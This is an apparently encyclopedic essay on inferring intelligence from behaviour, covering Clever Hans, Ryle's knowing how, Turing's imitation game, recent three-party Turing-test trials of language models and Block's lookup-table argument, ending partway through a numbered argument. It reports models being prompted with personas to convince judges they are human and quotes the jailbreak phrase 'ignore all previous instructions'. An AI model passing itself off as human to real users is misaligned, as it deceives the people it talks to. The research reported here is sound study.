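# Judging intelligence by behaviour, and how knowledge of intelligence relates to the power to act intelligently

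## How intelligence is inferred from behaviour, and the horse Clever Hans

Intelligence is, roughly, the capacity to think widely and well. People can't see it, so they infer it in one another, in some animals and increasingly in machines, mainly from behaviour such as answering questions, getting out of difficulties and learning from mistakes. Philosophers have long argued over how good that evidence is, and computer scientists later took up the argument. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, described the field's aim as making machines behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human being. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* points out that such a definition avoids the philosophical question of whether behaviour that indicates intelligence in a person also indicates it in a machine.

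Someone who learns how intelligent action arises may also become better at acting intelligently, or at building something that does. Understanding and ability often go together, but it is not obvious why.

### Other minds, and three kinds of evidence

Philosophers call the underlying difficulty the problem of other minds. People usually know what they are thinking without having to work it out, but they can judge what others are thinking only from their words, faces and conduct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* separates an everyday doubt about what someone else is thinking from a radical doubt about whether anyone else thinks at all. Judgements of intelligence mostly raise the everyday doubt, but philosophers' arguments against the radical one show what those judgements rest on.

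In 1865 John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument that other people have feelings. He knew from his own case that having a body like his is a precondition for feelings, and that feelings cause certain outward signs. Other people have similar bodies and show the same signs, so they probably have feelings too. Critics replied that this generalises from a single case, and that nobody could ever check the conclusion. Many philosophers now prefer an inference to the best explanation, on which other people's minds explain their conduct better than rival explanations do, such as God working them like puppets. This argument also covers species whose behaviour is unlike ours. Andrew Melnyk objects that outward behaviour cannot support the inference unless it is combined with knowledge of one's own case, and he suspects that a full answer needs several arguments together.

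Mill's argument starts from bodies, so it already uses more than conduct. People judge intelligence from three kinds of evidence. Behaviour is what a system does, including what it does when somebody changes its situation in a controlled way. Mechanism is the internal process that produces the behaviour. Origin is how the system came to be as it is, through its ancestry, upbringing and training. With another adult, all three support the same conclusion. She has the same sort of brain as we do and had the same sort of childhood, so a few sensible remarks are enough to persuade us. A horse has a related brain but a very different upbringing. A computer has neither a related brain nor a similar upbringing, so we rely much more on behaviour when we judge it.

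People also disagree about how behaviour relates to intelligence. On the constitutive reading, being intelligent just is behaving in the right way, while on the evidential reading, right behaviour is good but fallible evidence of something else. Ludwig Wittgenstein drew a similar contrast between symptoms, which support a hypothesis, and criteria, which are part of how a word is used. The match is not exact, because he did not mean that criteria strictly entail what they are criteria for, and interpreters still dispute what he did mean.

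### The horse that did fractions

Oskar Pfungst (1911), in *Clever Hans*, describes a show held daily at about noon in a courtyard in the north of Berlin. A former mathematics teacher named von Osten asked his horse Hans questions in German, and Hans replied by tapping his right forefoot or moving his head. Asked to add two fifths and a half, Hans tapped nine and then ten, meaning nine tenths. He also gave the factors of 28, told the time from a watch, spelled words using a numbered table of letters, and indicated which note to drop from a chord to make it pleasant. Experienced educators put him at the level of a child of thirteen or fourteen. Von Osten had taught him for four years, never took a fee for the show, and sincerely believed in the result.

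Most critics suspected fraud, but Hans also answered strangers when his owner was away, among them the zoologist Schillings, who had arrived a sceptic. In September 1904 thirteen men, including a circus manager, a zoo director, a physiologist and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, examined Hans in two sessions of more than four hours each. Different members watched von Osten's head, his eyes and each of his hands, and saw no signals. In their report of 12 September, they ruled out tricks and unintentional signs of any familiar kind. They did not claim that Hans could think, though many people read the report that way.

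The thirteen also gave weight to how Hans had been taught. Von Osten had used wooden pins and a counting frame, much as a primary school does with children. To teach the word "and", he would set up five pins, cover three with a cloth, let Hans tap two, then lift the cloth and say "and three". The report said that this had little in common with animal training. Children taught this way do learn arithmetic, but nobody had checked whether horses do.

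From 13 October to 29 November, Pfungst ran experiments on Hans with Stumpf and a colleague who kept the records, at first in a tent that shut out the crowd. Their main method was to give Hans problems whose answers nobody present knew. Pfungst held up number cards so that only the horse could see them. For sums, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans heard both. They then repeated the problem with the questioner knowing the answer. In one run, Hans tapped 14 when shown an 8 that von Osten had not seen, and tapped 8 once von Osten had seen the card.

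| Task | Questioner knew the answer | Questioner did not know it |
|---|---|---|
| Tap the number on a card | 98% of 42 right | 8% of 49 right |
| Find a named word in a row of placards | 14 of 14 right | 0 of 12 right |
| Add two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 right | 3 of 31 right |

To find out what Hans needed from the people around him, Pfungst put large blinders on him and stood to one side. Hans answered correctly in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner, and in 6% of the 35 in which he could not. Pfungst separately counted eleven more trials in which the observers could not tell whether Hans had glimpsed the questioner. In an earlier series with smaller blinders, 39 of 108 trials had been doubtful in this way, and Hans had answered 72% of those correctly. Counting them as trials in which he could not see would have led to the conclusion that he did not need to see,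 a mistake several observers had made.

Pfungst found the cue by watching von Osten closely. After setting a problem, a questioner bent forward slightly to look at the horse's foot, and Hans started tapping. At the right number, the questioner's tension eased and his head jerked up, often by less than a millimetre or so, and Hans stopped. Pfungst could then control the tapping himself. If he stooped to write a note, Hans began to tap without being asked a question. If he leaned further forward, Hans tapped faster. Von Osten leaned further forward for large numbers, which explained why Hans hurried through them. Admirers had taken this speed as a sign of intelligence.

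In the laboratory, Pfungst played the part of the horse. He asked 25 people to stand beside him and concentrate on a number while he tapped with his hand and watched their heads. All but two made the same involuntary movement, and none guessed what he was looking for. He also made Hans's typical mistakes, such as stopping one tap too early or too late.

### What the numbers prove

A little arithmetic shows why months of exhibitions had settled nothing while a few weeks of testing settled a great deal. Take two hypotheses. Either Hans has the ability (he reads the numerals), or there is a trick (he reacts to something the questioner does, on purpose or not). Bayes's theorem, in its odds form, gives the odds on ability after one has seen some behaviour:

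posterior odds = prior odds × P(behaviour | ability) / P(behaviour | trick)

The prior odds are the odds before seeing the behaviour. P(behaviour | ability) is the probability of the behaviour if Hans has the ability, and likewise for the trick.

When the questioner knows what is on the card, a horse that reads numerals should be right nearly every time, and so should a horse that picks up cues from the questioner. If the probability of a right answer is 0.98 for both, the ratio of the two probabilities is 1, so a right answer doesn't change the odds between the two explanations. More right answers of this kind don't change the odds either, however many spectators see them.

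If the questioner does not know the number, a horse that depends on cues has to guess. Suppose it is right one time in ten, in line with Pfungst's view that even the few right answers were luck. Suppose also, to be generous to von Osten, that an ignorant questioner unsettles a horse that can read so badly that it gets only half the cards right. A right answer then multiplies the odds on ability by 0.5/0.1, which is 5, and a wrong one multiplies them by 0.5/0.9, about 0.56. Hans got 4 cards right and 45 wrong. Since 5⁴ × (5/9)⁴⁵ is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, a believer who began at a million to one in favour ought to have finished at roughly 500 to one against. The exact figure means little, because the one half and the one tenth are illustrative guesses and trials with one temperamental horse are not fully independent, but it would take very odd guesses to make these results count in favour of ability.

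The denominator, P(behaviour | trick), is hard to estimate because it must include tricks that nobody has thought of yet. In September the commission had in effect judged it to be low because a circus manager who knew the tricks of the trade could find none in use. That estimate covered only the tricks he knew. Stumpf admitted afterwards that he had half expected some faint nasal whispering, and that he could not believe a horse would see movements that the circus manager missed.

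Von Osten explained the failures by saying that Hans could tell when a questioner was ignorant, lost respect for him and played pranks. This reply relies on a real distinction between competence (what a system can do) and performance (what it does on a given occasion). A poor performance never strictly rules out the competence. Pfungst dealt with the more ordinary excuse, that the horse was tired or in a bad mood, by alternating the two kinds of trial, so that either problem would have spoiled both. Alternation does not help against von Osten's version, because the supposed pranks come exactly when the questioner is ignorant. A horse that could read but refused to read for ignorant questioners would also score about 8%, so the fraction returns to near 1.

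Another experiment answers the objection that Hans failed because he despised ignorant questioners or resented blinders. Pfungst asked Hans to add 3 and 4, and did not move until the fourteenth tap. He knew the answer and stood in plain view of Hans, who wore no blinders. Hans tapped 14, but a horse that could add would have stopped at 7. Twenty-six tests of this sort came out the same way.

Better behavioural tests corrected the mistake that poorer ones had encouraged, without anyone having to look inside Hans's head. They even revealed something about the mechanism, by showing which sense he used and what he was responding to. Hans is therefore no objection to the constitutive reading. Its defenders can say that his behaviour, across all the conditions Pfungst tried, was not that of an animal that counts. To separate the two readings, one would need a system that behaved correctly under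 every test and still seemed to lack intelligence.

The tests show that Hans did not calculate, but they are much weaker evidence about what horses could do under some other schooling. Stumpf went too far when he wrote that if four years of such patient teaching produced no trace of conceptual thought, then the old philosophers were right about animals at least up to the hoofed ones. Hans had found an easier way to earn his carrots within that teaching, so he had little reason to learn to count. Many tests are lopsided in this way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for example, interprets Alan Turing's conversation test as one that can qualify a machine as intelligent but cannot disqualify it.

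### Shortcuts and simpler explanations

A shortcut is a cue that yields right answers on a test without the ability the test is meant to measure. Hans's shortcut took considerable talent, though not in arithmetic. He reliably picked up movements that trained observers missed, from up to three and a half metres away.

Students of animal behaviour already had a rule against overestimating animals. George Romanes had studied animals by imagining what he would do in their place, which is Mill's argument from analogy applied to other species. Conwy Lloyd Morgan answered with the principle now called Morgan's canon: do not attribute behaviour to a higher mental faculty if a lower one can explain it. In terms of the odds formula, following the canon means giving the lower-faculty hypothesis higher prior odds, which evidence can still overturn. The canon does not show that any particular hypothesis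 of this kind is true. Many were proposed in Berlin in 1904, including one that attributed Hans's answers to von Osten's slouch hat, which failed because Schillings usually worked bare-headed or in a cap. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, pair the canon with a warning from the ethologist Frans de Waal, who holds that researchers have often mistaken their own failure to detect an ability for its absence.

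Cherep and colleagues argue that AI agents need the kind of testing that animals get, because two systems can reach the same result in different ways. One of their examples comes from simulated walking. Researchers commonly train walking controllers by reinforcement learning (trial, error and reward) and score them on standard benchmarks. In 2023, Raffin and colleagues tested a far simpler controller, a set of oscillators that drive the legs in a fixed rhythm and use no sensor readings. It was competitive on the usual benchmarks. A good score on them is therefore not enough to show that a controller senses how the body is moving and responds, although the learned controllers may do so.

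To tell the two kinds of controller apart, the researchers interfered with their sensory input, much as Pfungst had done with Hans. When the sensors were noisy, the learned controllers performed sharply worse, while the oscillators performed as before. Unlike in Hans's case, the system using the shortcut was the more robust one, and an engineer might well prefer it for some purposes. But because the shortcut can produce a high score, the score is not reliable evidence of the ability being tested.

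### Whether behaviour is the only test

The claim that behaviour is the only test of intelligence is hard to believe in its strong form, which is that nothing else counts as evidence. A surgeon has good reason to think an anaesthetised patient is intelligent, even though the patient is doing nothing, because the patient has a human brain and a human history. A defender of the claim can reply that the patient behaved intelligently yesterday, but the surgeon may never have seen the patient awake.

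The weak form is more plausible. On this view, mechanism and origin can also be evidence of intelligence, but people learned to interpret such evidence by checking it against behaviour. We treat a human brain as a sign of intelligence because we have seen what people with such brains do. The case of Hans supports the weak form. His schooling persuaded educators because children who receive that kind of schooling tend to be able to do arithmetic. They were misled because they applied the same evidence to a horse without checking whether it held there too.

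### Knowing how and knowing that

The best-known philosophical account of ability is Gilbert Ryle's, from 1949. He distinguished knowing that, which is knowing a fact (for example, that a certain team won the championship), from knowing how, which is being able to do something, such as swim. Ryle took knowing how to be a complex of dispositions, or tendencies to act in certain ways in certain circumstances. His opponents, called intellectualists, hold that knowing how consists of knowing facts.

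Ryle's main argument against them is a regress, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* quotes. Suppose that to do anything intelligently, a person must first consider some fact about how to do it. She can consider that fact intelligently or stupidly. To do so intelligently, she must first consider another fact, and do that intelligently as well, and so on, so she would never get started. Since people do act intelligently, the supposition must be false. If Ryle is right, the intelligence lies in how somebody acts rather than in silent theorising beforehand, which suggests that behaviour is more than a symptom of intelligence.

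Ryle's view was close to orthodoxy for half a century before Stanley and Williamson challenged it in *Knowing How* (2001). On their account, knowing how to swim is knowing, of some way of swimming, that one could swim that way oneself. They argue that the regress does not arise because people can use knowledge without separately considering it. For example, someone who knows that a door opens with a push can push it without first thinking about that fact.

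A swimming teacher may point at a swimmer and truthfully tell a pupil, "You could swim that way too." The pupil now knows this fact but still can't swim. Stanley and Williamson therefore require the pupil to know it under a "practical mode of presentation", which roughly means grasping the way of swimming as something to do rather than something to look at. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* replies on Ryle's behalf that the regress then starts again, since one can ask whether the person entertains the fact in the right mode, and what makes her do that properly. Other critics cite Henry M., who could not retain new facts after brain surgery but could still learn new skills. Philosophers have not settled the matter, though the practical mode of presentation seems to reintroduce much of what Ryle meant by ability.

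Pfungst's own experience fits fairly well with Ryle's distinction between knowing how and knowing that. At first he got answers from Hans without realising that he was moving his head. When he wanted a 7, Hans gave him one 53% of the time. In the second half of his trials the figure was 96%, and he credited the improvement to himself rather than the horse, although he still was not controlling the movement on purpose. He had learned how to cue Hans before he learned that his movements were the cue. Once he knew this, he could produce any of Hans's responses at will. In the laboratory, though, such knowledge could interfere. One man who had some idea of which movements mattered grew tense, and Pfungst's success in reading him fell from 73% to 20%.

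The phrase "knowledge of intelligence" similarly has two meanings. It can mean a theory of how intelligence works, or the ability to recognise or predict intelligent action, which a good teacher may have with little or no theory. Von Osten had a quite detailed theory of how number concepts form in a horse, yet he could not tell a horse that counted from one that watched his head. The circus manager could recognise all the usual kinds of trained signal but missed von Osten's head movements. Having one kind of knowledge does not guarantee having the other, but a theory does need someone who can judge the cases. Stanley and Williamson (2017) argue in *Skill* that knowing a fact can rest on being good at something, as when a practised taster recognises a Bordeaux or a researcher can tell which of two theories is stronger. Stumpf thought that Pfungst found the cue because earlier laboratory work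 had trained him to see very small, brief movements.

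## The imitation game, from Turing's proposal to the trials of 2025 and 2026

Hans could answer only by tapping or moving his head, so Pfungst could ask him only a narrow range of questions. An examiner can question a language-using machine on any subject. René Descartes claimed in the *Discourse on the Method* (1637) that such questioning would always expose the machine.

### Descartes's two tests

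Descartes imagined automata that looked like people and gave two tests for telling them from real people. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (Pizzochero and Dellaferrera, 2025) quotes both. The first test is language. He thought a machine might produce words but would never arrange them to reply appropriately to whatever anyone said to it, as even the dullest person can. The second test is action across the whole range of life. A machine might do some things as well as people or better, but it would fail at others, and those failures would show that it had been acting from the arrangement of its parts and not from knowledge.

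Both tests rest on the same argument. Descartes wrote that reason is "a universal instrument" that serves in every situation, while a machine needs a special arrangement of parts for each particular action. Life presents more situations than any machine could have arrangements for. He called success "morally impossible", which in his time meant too improbable to take seriously, not self-contradictory. So he was partly making an estimate about engineering, and that estimate has held up poorly. A single programmable computer can carry out any number of procedures. A language model, a neural network trained to predict text and then usually to answer questions, composes replies to sentences that nobody prepared it for. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera think such models appear to do what Descartes declared inconceivable. They mean the language test, since a chatbot does not take the action test.

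Descartes was better justified in asking for breadth. A shortcut for one kind of question will usually fail on others, so a wide range of good answers lowers one term in the odds formula, the probability of the behaviour given a trick. But breadth is good evidence only where no single trick covers the whole range, and Hans's trick of watching the questioner's head worked equally well for fractions, spelling and music.

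### Turing's two games

The mathematician Alan Turing knew of Descartes's language test, but his own first test concerned chess. In a 1948 report he described a "paper machine", a person with pencil and paper who follows a set of rules exactly as a computer would. In the test, a weak chess player sends his moves to another room, where his opponent is either a second weak player or the operator of the paper machine. Turing wrote that the first player may find it quite difficult to tell which opponent he is facing, and that he had tried a rougher form of the experiment himself. Proudfoot's *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* quotes the whole passage, which most writers on Turing overlook.

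Just before it, Turing remarked that how far we regard something as behaving intelligently is determined "as much by our own state of mind and training" as by the thing itself. If we can explain and predict what it does, or can see little plan behind it, we are hardly tempted to imagine intelligence there. One person may therefore consider an object intelligent while another, who has found out its rules, does not.

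Pfungst looks like Turing's second man, since he had found out the rules of Hans's tapping, but he also showed that the crowd was mistaken about the horse. Turing's second man need not have discovered a mistake. Someone who has read the paper machine's rules still knows that it plays a passable game of chess, though he may no longer want to call it clever.

In his 1950 paper, Turing dropped the chess and allowed questions on almost any subject. In the first version of the game, a man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who knows them only as X and Y and exchanges typed messages with both. The man tries to make the interrogator mistake him for the woman, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. At the end the interrogator must say which is which. Then a machine takes the man's part, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will decide wrongly as often as before. He offered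 this question as a replacement for "Can machines think?", which he thought too meaningless to discuss. Scholars dispute whether the machine is supposed to pass for a woman or for a human of either sex, and most follow the second reading.

In this design, a machine passes if it fools interrogators about as often as the man does. Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this was a forecast about machines around the year 2000, not the criterion for passing. Many later testers confused the two. In a 1952 radio discussion, Turing described a third version, with a jury in place of the interrogator, and guessed that it would take at least a hundred years for a machine to pass.

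### What Turing thought the game would prove

One tradition reads the game constitutively, as an operational definition on which a machine thinks if and only if it behaves in the game as a person would. Wolfe Mays, who worked with Turing in Manchester, called the criterion behaviourist as early as 1952, and Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges reads it the same way. Supporters of this reading can cite Turing's wish to replace the question "Can machines think?" with one about the game, and his description of the game as a criterion for thinking. But Turing said on the radio that he did not want to define thinking, and that if he had to, he could say little more than that it was a sort of buzzing in his head. Proudfoot (2020), in *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications*, adds that a behaviourist would have no reason to design such a game, since he could give the machine some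 tasks and mark the results without hiding it beside a human rival and relying on a judge who might be gullible.

On James Moor's evidential reading, a machine that passes a rigorous test gives us good inductive grounds for crediting it with thought, much as we credit other people with thought because it explains what they do. A later failure can then overturn an earlier pass, which seems right. Turing's own words support this reading less well. When Max Newman said in the radio discussion that the rules did not allow anyone to go behind the scenes and criticise the machine's method, Turing agreed. He also said that once we can see cause and effect working themselves out in a brain, we regard the process as "unimaginative donkey-work" and no longer as thinking. Proudfoot takes these remarks to rule out Moor's reading, but the exchange with Newman doesn't rule it out, because a test can forbid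 some kinds of inspection and still provide evidence, as a blind tasting does about wine.

Proudfoot's own proposal starts from the heading Turing gave his 1948 passage, "Intelligence as an emotional concept". She takes him to mean that intelligence is response-dependent, as colour is on some theories, where a thing is red if and only if it looks red to normal people in normal conditions. Her version for machines gives only a sufficient condition: a computer is intelligent if, in an unrestricted imitation game, it appears intelligent to an average interrogator. This explains features of the game that puzzled other readers, such as why the score depends on the interrogator's decision and why Turing kept experts out. It also has the most direct support in what he wrote. Its weak point is that his 1948 sentence concerns how far we *regard* something as intelligent, so someone who believes that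 intelligence is an ordinary and sometimes hidden fact about the object could agree with it.

Stevan Harnad was less concerned with what Turing meant than with what a sufficient test would require. He ranked tests by difficulty. Conversation by text comes fairly low, and above it he put the Total Turing Test, in which a robot must also do what people do with their bodies, and above that a test that compares the machine's insides with ours. Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025), in *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, mention a further version by Paul Schweizer, in which the machine must develop human abilities by itself. Harnad thus brings back Descartes's action test and then adds mechanism, while Schweizer adds origin. Turing gives them slender support, because he chose typed messages in order to keep physical abilities out of it. (He did consider giving a machine sense organs,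 but as a way to teach it.)

### ELIZA and the chatbot contests

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that conversed like a psychotherapist. It looked for key words in what people typed and used fixed rules to turn their sentences into questions. If someone mentioned their mother, it might ask to hear more about their family. People credited it with understanding anyway, a tendency researchers call the ELIZA effect. In 1972 physicians had difficulty telling transcripts of Parry, a program that imitated a paranoid patient, from those of real patients.

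From 1991 to 2019 an annual contest, the Loebner Prize, rewarded the most humanlike program. Critics complained that it encouraged gimmicks. In 2014 the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed the Turing test. The organisers had used Turing's 70% forecast as their pass mark. The boy's supposed age and nationality gave judges a reason to excuse the chatbot's odd answers.

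Language models made the question serious again. *Who are you?* describes an online game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a model. Players who faced a model identified it only 60% of the time. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, then both cognitive scientists at UC San Diego, ran five-minute two-party games in which judges took GPT-4 for human 54% of the time and GPT-4o 77% of the time. Judges in two-party games can compare the answers only with their own idea of a person, while judges in Turing's three-party game question a real person alongside the machine.

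### The trials of Jones and Bergen

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported the first three-party trials that a language model had passed. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), came out in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026 and added a longer trial. Jones and Bergen preregistered the studies, meaning they recorded their hypotheses before collecting the data.

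They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and, separately, 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness. The judge had a split screen, with the witness on one side and a machine on the other, and could type to both for up to five minutes before deciding which was the person. The median game lasted 4.2 minutes and contained eight messages. The machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA.

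All the language models received a prompt with the rules of the game, some recent news and an instruction to convince the judge that they were human. In some games, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa also received the persona of a rather introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose this persona after trying five prompts on seven models. The table gives the share of games in which the judge picked the machine as the human.

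| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Turing's 70% forecast would be a poor pass mark, because ELIZA, a program from 1966, came within three points of meeting it. Judges recruited through Prolific identified ELIZA correctly 73% of the time.

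Jones and Bergen set the pass mark at 50%, the rate at which judges would choose the machine as the human if they guessed between the two witnesses. Turing's own pass mark was the judges' error rate when the game is played between a man and a woman. Temtsin and colleagues had people play that game 37 times, and 16 of the 37 judges (43%) identified the man, which is not significantly different from guessing. The two pass marks are therefore roughly the same, at least for players like theirs.

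A model passes at 50% when judges fail to find a difference between it and a person, but careless judges would fail to find one too. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check for this. Judges did distinguish it from the people it competed with, so they weren't just guessing, but this shows only that they could detect a difference as large as the one between ELIZA and a person. GPT-4.5 without the persona won 42% of its 76 games on Prolific, which was not significantly below 50%, so by the same rule it would count as a pass in that group, though it might well have failed with a larger sample.

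The result for GPT-4.5 with the persona is much stronger because it lies well above the line in both groups. It is also odd, because the judges could in a sense tell the two witnesses apart but drew the wrong conclusion from the difference. They picked the machine as human in 73% of these games and the person in 27%. Each witness was equally likely to be the machine before the verdict, so by Bayes's theorem the judges' choice raised the odds that the chosen witness was the machine from even to 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7 to 1. Anyone who knew this could have been right in 73% of the games by reversing every verdict.

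In *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) argue that a machine can't be better at being human than humans are, and that a score like this one shows that the experiment was faulty. Jones and Bergen reply that one of any two people will usually fit a judge's idea of a human being better than the other, and that a machine can fit it better than most people do. The reply seems right, but it means that the score measures how well a witness matches the judge's expectations.

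### What the judges went by

In 61% of games, the judges made small talk about the witness's day or job, and in half they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they explained their verdicts, they most often cited linguistic style (27%) and the flow of the conversation (23%), and many said they could just tell.

Judges did best when they typed something bizarre or tried a "jailbreak", such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Few judges did either, and those who did may have been shrewder to begin with, so the tactics themselves may not explain the better results. Judges were also more likely to be right when the reason they gave for their verdict was that the witness didn't know something. Some who chose ELIZA as the human said it was too sarcastic or too rude to be an AI.

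GPT-4o without a persona scored no better than ELIZA. The two got about the same result even though GPT-4o can write essays and solve many mathematical problems and ELIZA can do neither, so the judges in those games weren't responding to general ability.

GPT-4.5 and LLaMa could convincingly play a young person when somebody had described one to them, but they did much worse when told only to convince the judge that they were human. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* quotes Bergen as saying that the models can appear humanlike but may be less able to work out what appearing humanlike would take. Jones and Bergen don't think that the need for a persona undermines the pass, because every AI system requires some instruction and because developers could train a model to behave the same way without a prompt. That is a fair answer if the claim is only that a machine can pass,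 but the researchers still supplied some of the insight into people that the machine used to pass.

In a trial in Finland, reported in *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.2 the description of the experiment that the human players received and asked it to write its own role prompt. They added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answers. They had predicted that judges would identify the machine, because Finnish makes up little of the text that models learn from and everyday Finnish differs a good deal from the written language. The judges got 17 final verdicts right and 16 wrong, and three were undecided. The model had apparently supplied for itself the kind of role prompt that Jones and Bergen had to supply in 2025. However, the trial included no comparison without a role prompt, so it doesn't show how much this one helped.

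### Whether these were Turing's test

Several critics object that a few minutes' chat with casual judges is too easy to count as a Turing test. Temtsin and colleagues published a stricter trial in January 2025, before Jones and Bergen's results appeared. They set no time limit and kept the players in separate rooms at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. All but one of the 37 judges identified GPT-4-Turbo. Games against the machine averaged about 14 minutes, and games between a man and a woman about 24. Only four of the 74 games ended within five minutes. In a smaller trial by Ricardo Restrepo Echavarría, with chats of about seven minutes, judges identified GPT-4 in nine games out of ten.

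The critics read Turing correctly on the time limit. Jones and Bergen write that Turing suggested five minutes, but he mentioned five minutes only in his forecast. But he did ask for untrained judges. In 1952 he said the jury should not be expert about machines, so Temtsin and colleagues excluded people from computer science and philosophy.

The stricter trial does not show that more time would have helped Jones and Bergen's judges. It used an older model, GPT-4-Turbo, and prompted it to answer in formal language with frequent grammatical errors. The prompt alone might account for much of the gap, given how much the persona mattered in San Diego. Rahimov and colleagues credit the long conversations, but Temtsin and colleagues found no significant effect of length on whether judges were right. That finding is also hard to interpret, because the judges could stop whenever they liked and presumably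 stopped early when they felt sure.

Rahimov and colleagues also object that participants in the San Diego trials switched between judging and being judged, which may have confused them, and earned nothing extra for a correct verdict. In their own trial, Rahimov's team gave each person a single role, checked with a short quiz that people understood it, and doubled the pay of both judge and human witness if the judge was right. Judges identified a prompted model in 22 of 31 games, or 71%. In a two-minute version with one chat window and no bonus, they had identified the model in 18 of 41 games, or 44%.

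The comparison suggests that judges do better when they are motivated and can compare the machine with a person, though the two versions differed in too many ways to say which change mattered. It provides little evidence about GPT-4.5, because the critics used Llama 3.2 1B, which has about one four-hundredth as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as LLaMa-3.1-405B. Their games lasted five minutes, as in San Diego.

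To test whether longer games would change the results, Jones and Bergen ran a third study, which they include in the 2026 paper. They recruited 205 people through Prolific for 396 games. Every game lasted the full 15 minutes, and the median conversation had 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. Judges picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. GPT-5's lead over the human witnesses was only marginally significant after correction for testing several hypotheses (p = 0.05). Both models still passed, so the passes in the shorter games were probably not due to a shortage of time. GPT-5 may have scored lower than GPT-4.5 because of the longer chats, the different model or chance.

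The Finnish games were a less demanding test than their length of 30 to 100 minutes suggests, because each judge asked only about five questions on average. Most of the time presumably went on thinking and typing. The sample was also small, and the result of 36 games is compatible with judges who would be right about two times in three in the long run. The trial also included no weak program like ELIZA to check that the judges were paying attention.

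Nobody has yet shown in these trials that a model would pass as human through hours of questioning by experts with money at stake. Jones and Bergen propose longer games, expert judges, incentives and practice with feedback. They also found that people who knew more about language models, or used chatbots more often, were not consistently better judges, so ordinary familiarity seems to help little.

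### What a pass is worth

A model that passes can at least stand in for a stranger in a short typed conversation without the other person noticing. This takes considerable skill with language, because the model has to follow what the judge says, keep its story consistent and strike the right tone for about twenty messages. Segersven and Henttonen think that people who dismiss this as mimicry underrate how much one must know to pass as a member of a community. In an earlier trial with rock climbers, a model used the slang and got the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear.

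Jones and Bergen argue that tricks of style cannot be the whole explanation, since the machine has to look more human than the real person in at least half the games. But both witnesses are making small talk, and eight messages about jobs and weekends give neither much chance to show intelligence, so the machine can win without having much of it. Turing's game is demanding because the judge may ask anything, but in most of these games the judges did not use that freedom. A relaxed, slangy manner works for any topic of small talk, much as head-watching worked for both fractions and music. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures humanlikeness more than intelligence. Their results have since entered a wider dispute over whether language models have general intelligence, but they can provide only part of the evidence.

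In Finland, judges who went by language, especially colloquial phrases, were wrong more often than right. Those who asked about memories and tastes, or tested for known weaknesses of language models, did somewhat better. Yet half of the judges started with language, which had presumably been a useful cue with older, stiffer chatbots but now misled them. Since judges can learn, a pass applies only to a particular group of people at a particular time.

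It also matters what judges think intelligence looks like. In 1950 Turing could assume that a machine would give itself away by being too stupid. The exception was arithmetic, where he expected it to hide that it was too good. Judges now often take ignorance as a sign that a witness is human. This is awkward for Proudfoot's reading that a machine counts as intelligent if it *appears intelligent* to an average interrogator. If a judge picks a machine as human because it didn't know something, the judge has not found it intelligent, so that win does not meet Proudfoot's condition.

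## Block's lookup table: could a machine without intelligence behave intelligently in every case?

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would reply well to anything at all and still have no intelligence. Separating the constitutive reading from the evidential one takes such a machine, because Hans and the chatbots that succeeded at a few minutes of small talk could not reply well to everything.

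Block's machine uses memory in place of thinking to hold a conversation. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) illustrates this with multiplication tables. A child who knows the single-digit products by heart has less to work out, and a child who had memorised the product of every pair of three-digit numbers would never need to multiply them.

### The machine and the argument

A judge and the machine type to each other for up to an hour. Beforehand, a very large team of programmers has written out every conversation of that length in which the second party always makes sense. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second line. When the judge answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three lines, picks one and types the fourth, and so on. In a tidier version,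 the programmers write a tree with a single reply to each thing the judge could say at each point. Block suggests that they write the replies his Aunt Bertha would give. The only knowledge of intelligence they need is the ability to recognise a sensible reply, so they could write the tree without a theory of how Aunt Bertha thinks.

The argument has six steps:

1. A test conversation has a maximum length. People type at a limited speed on a finite keyboard, so only finitely many conversations are possible.
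2. The conversations in which one party always replies sensibly are therefore finite in number too, and programmers could in principle list them.
3. A machine that stored this list, and did nothing except look up its next line, could reply sensibly to anything a judge typed.
4. Such a machine has no intelligence.
5. So the capacity to reply sensibly, whatever anyone says, is not sufficient for intelligence.
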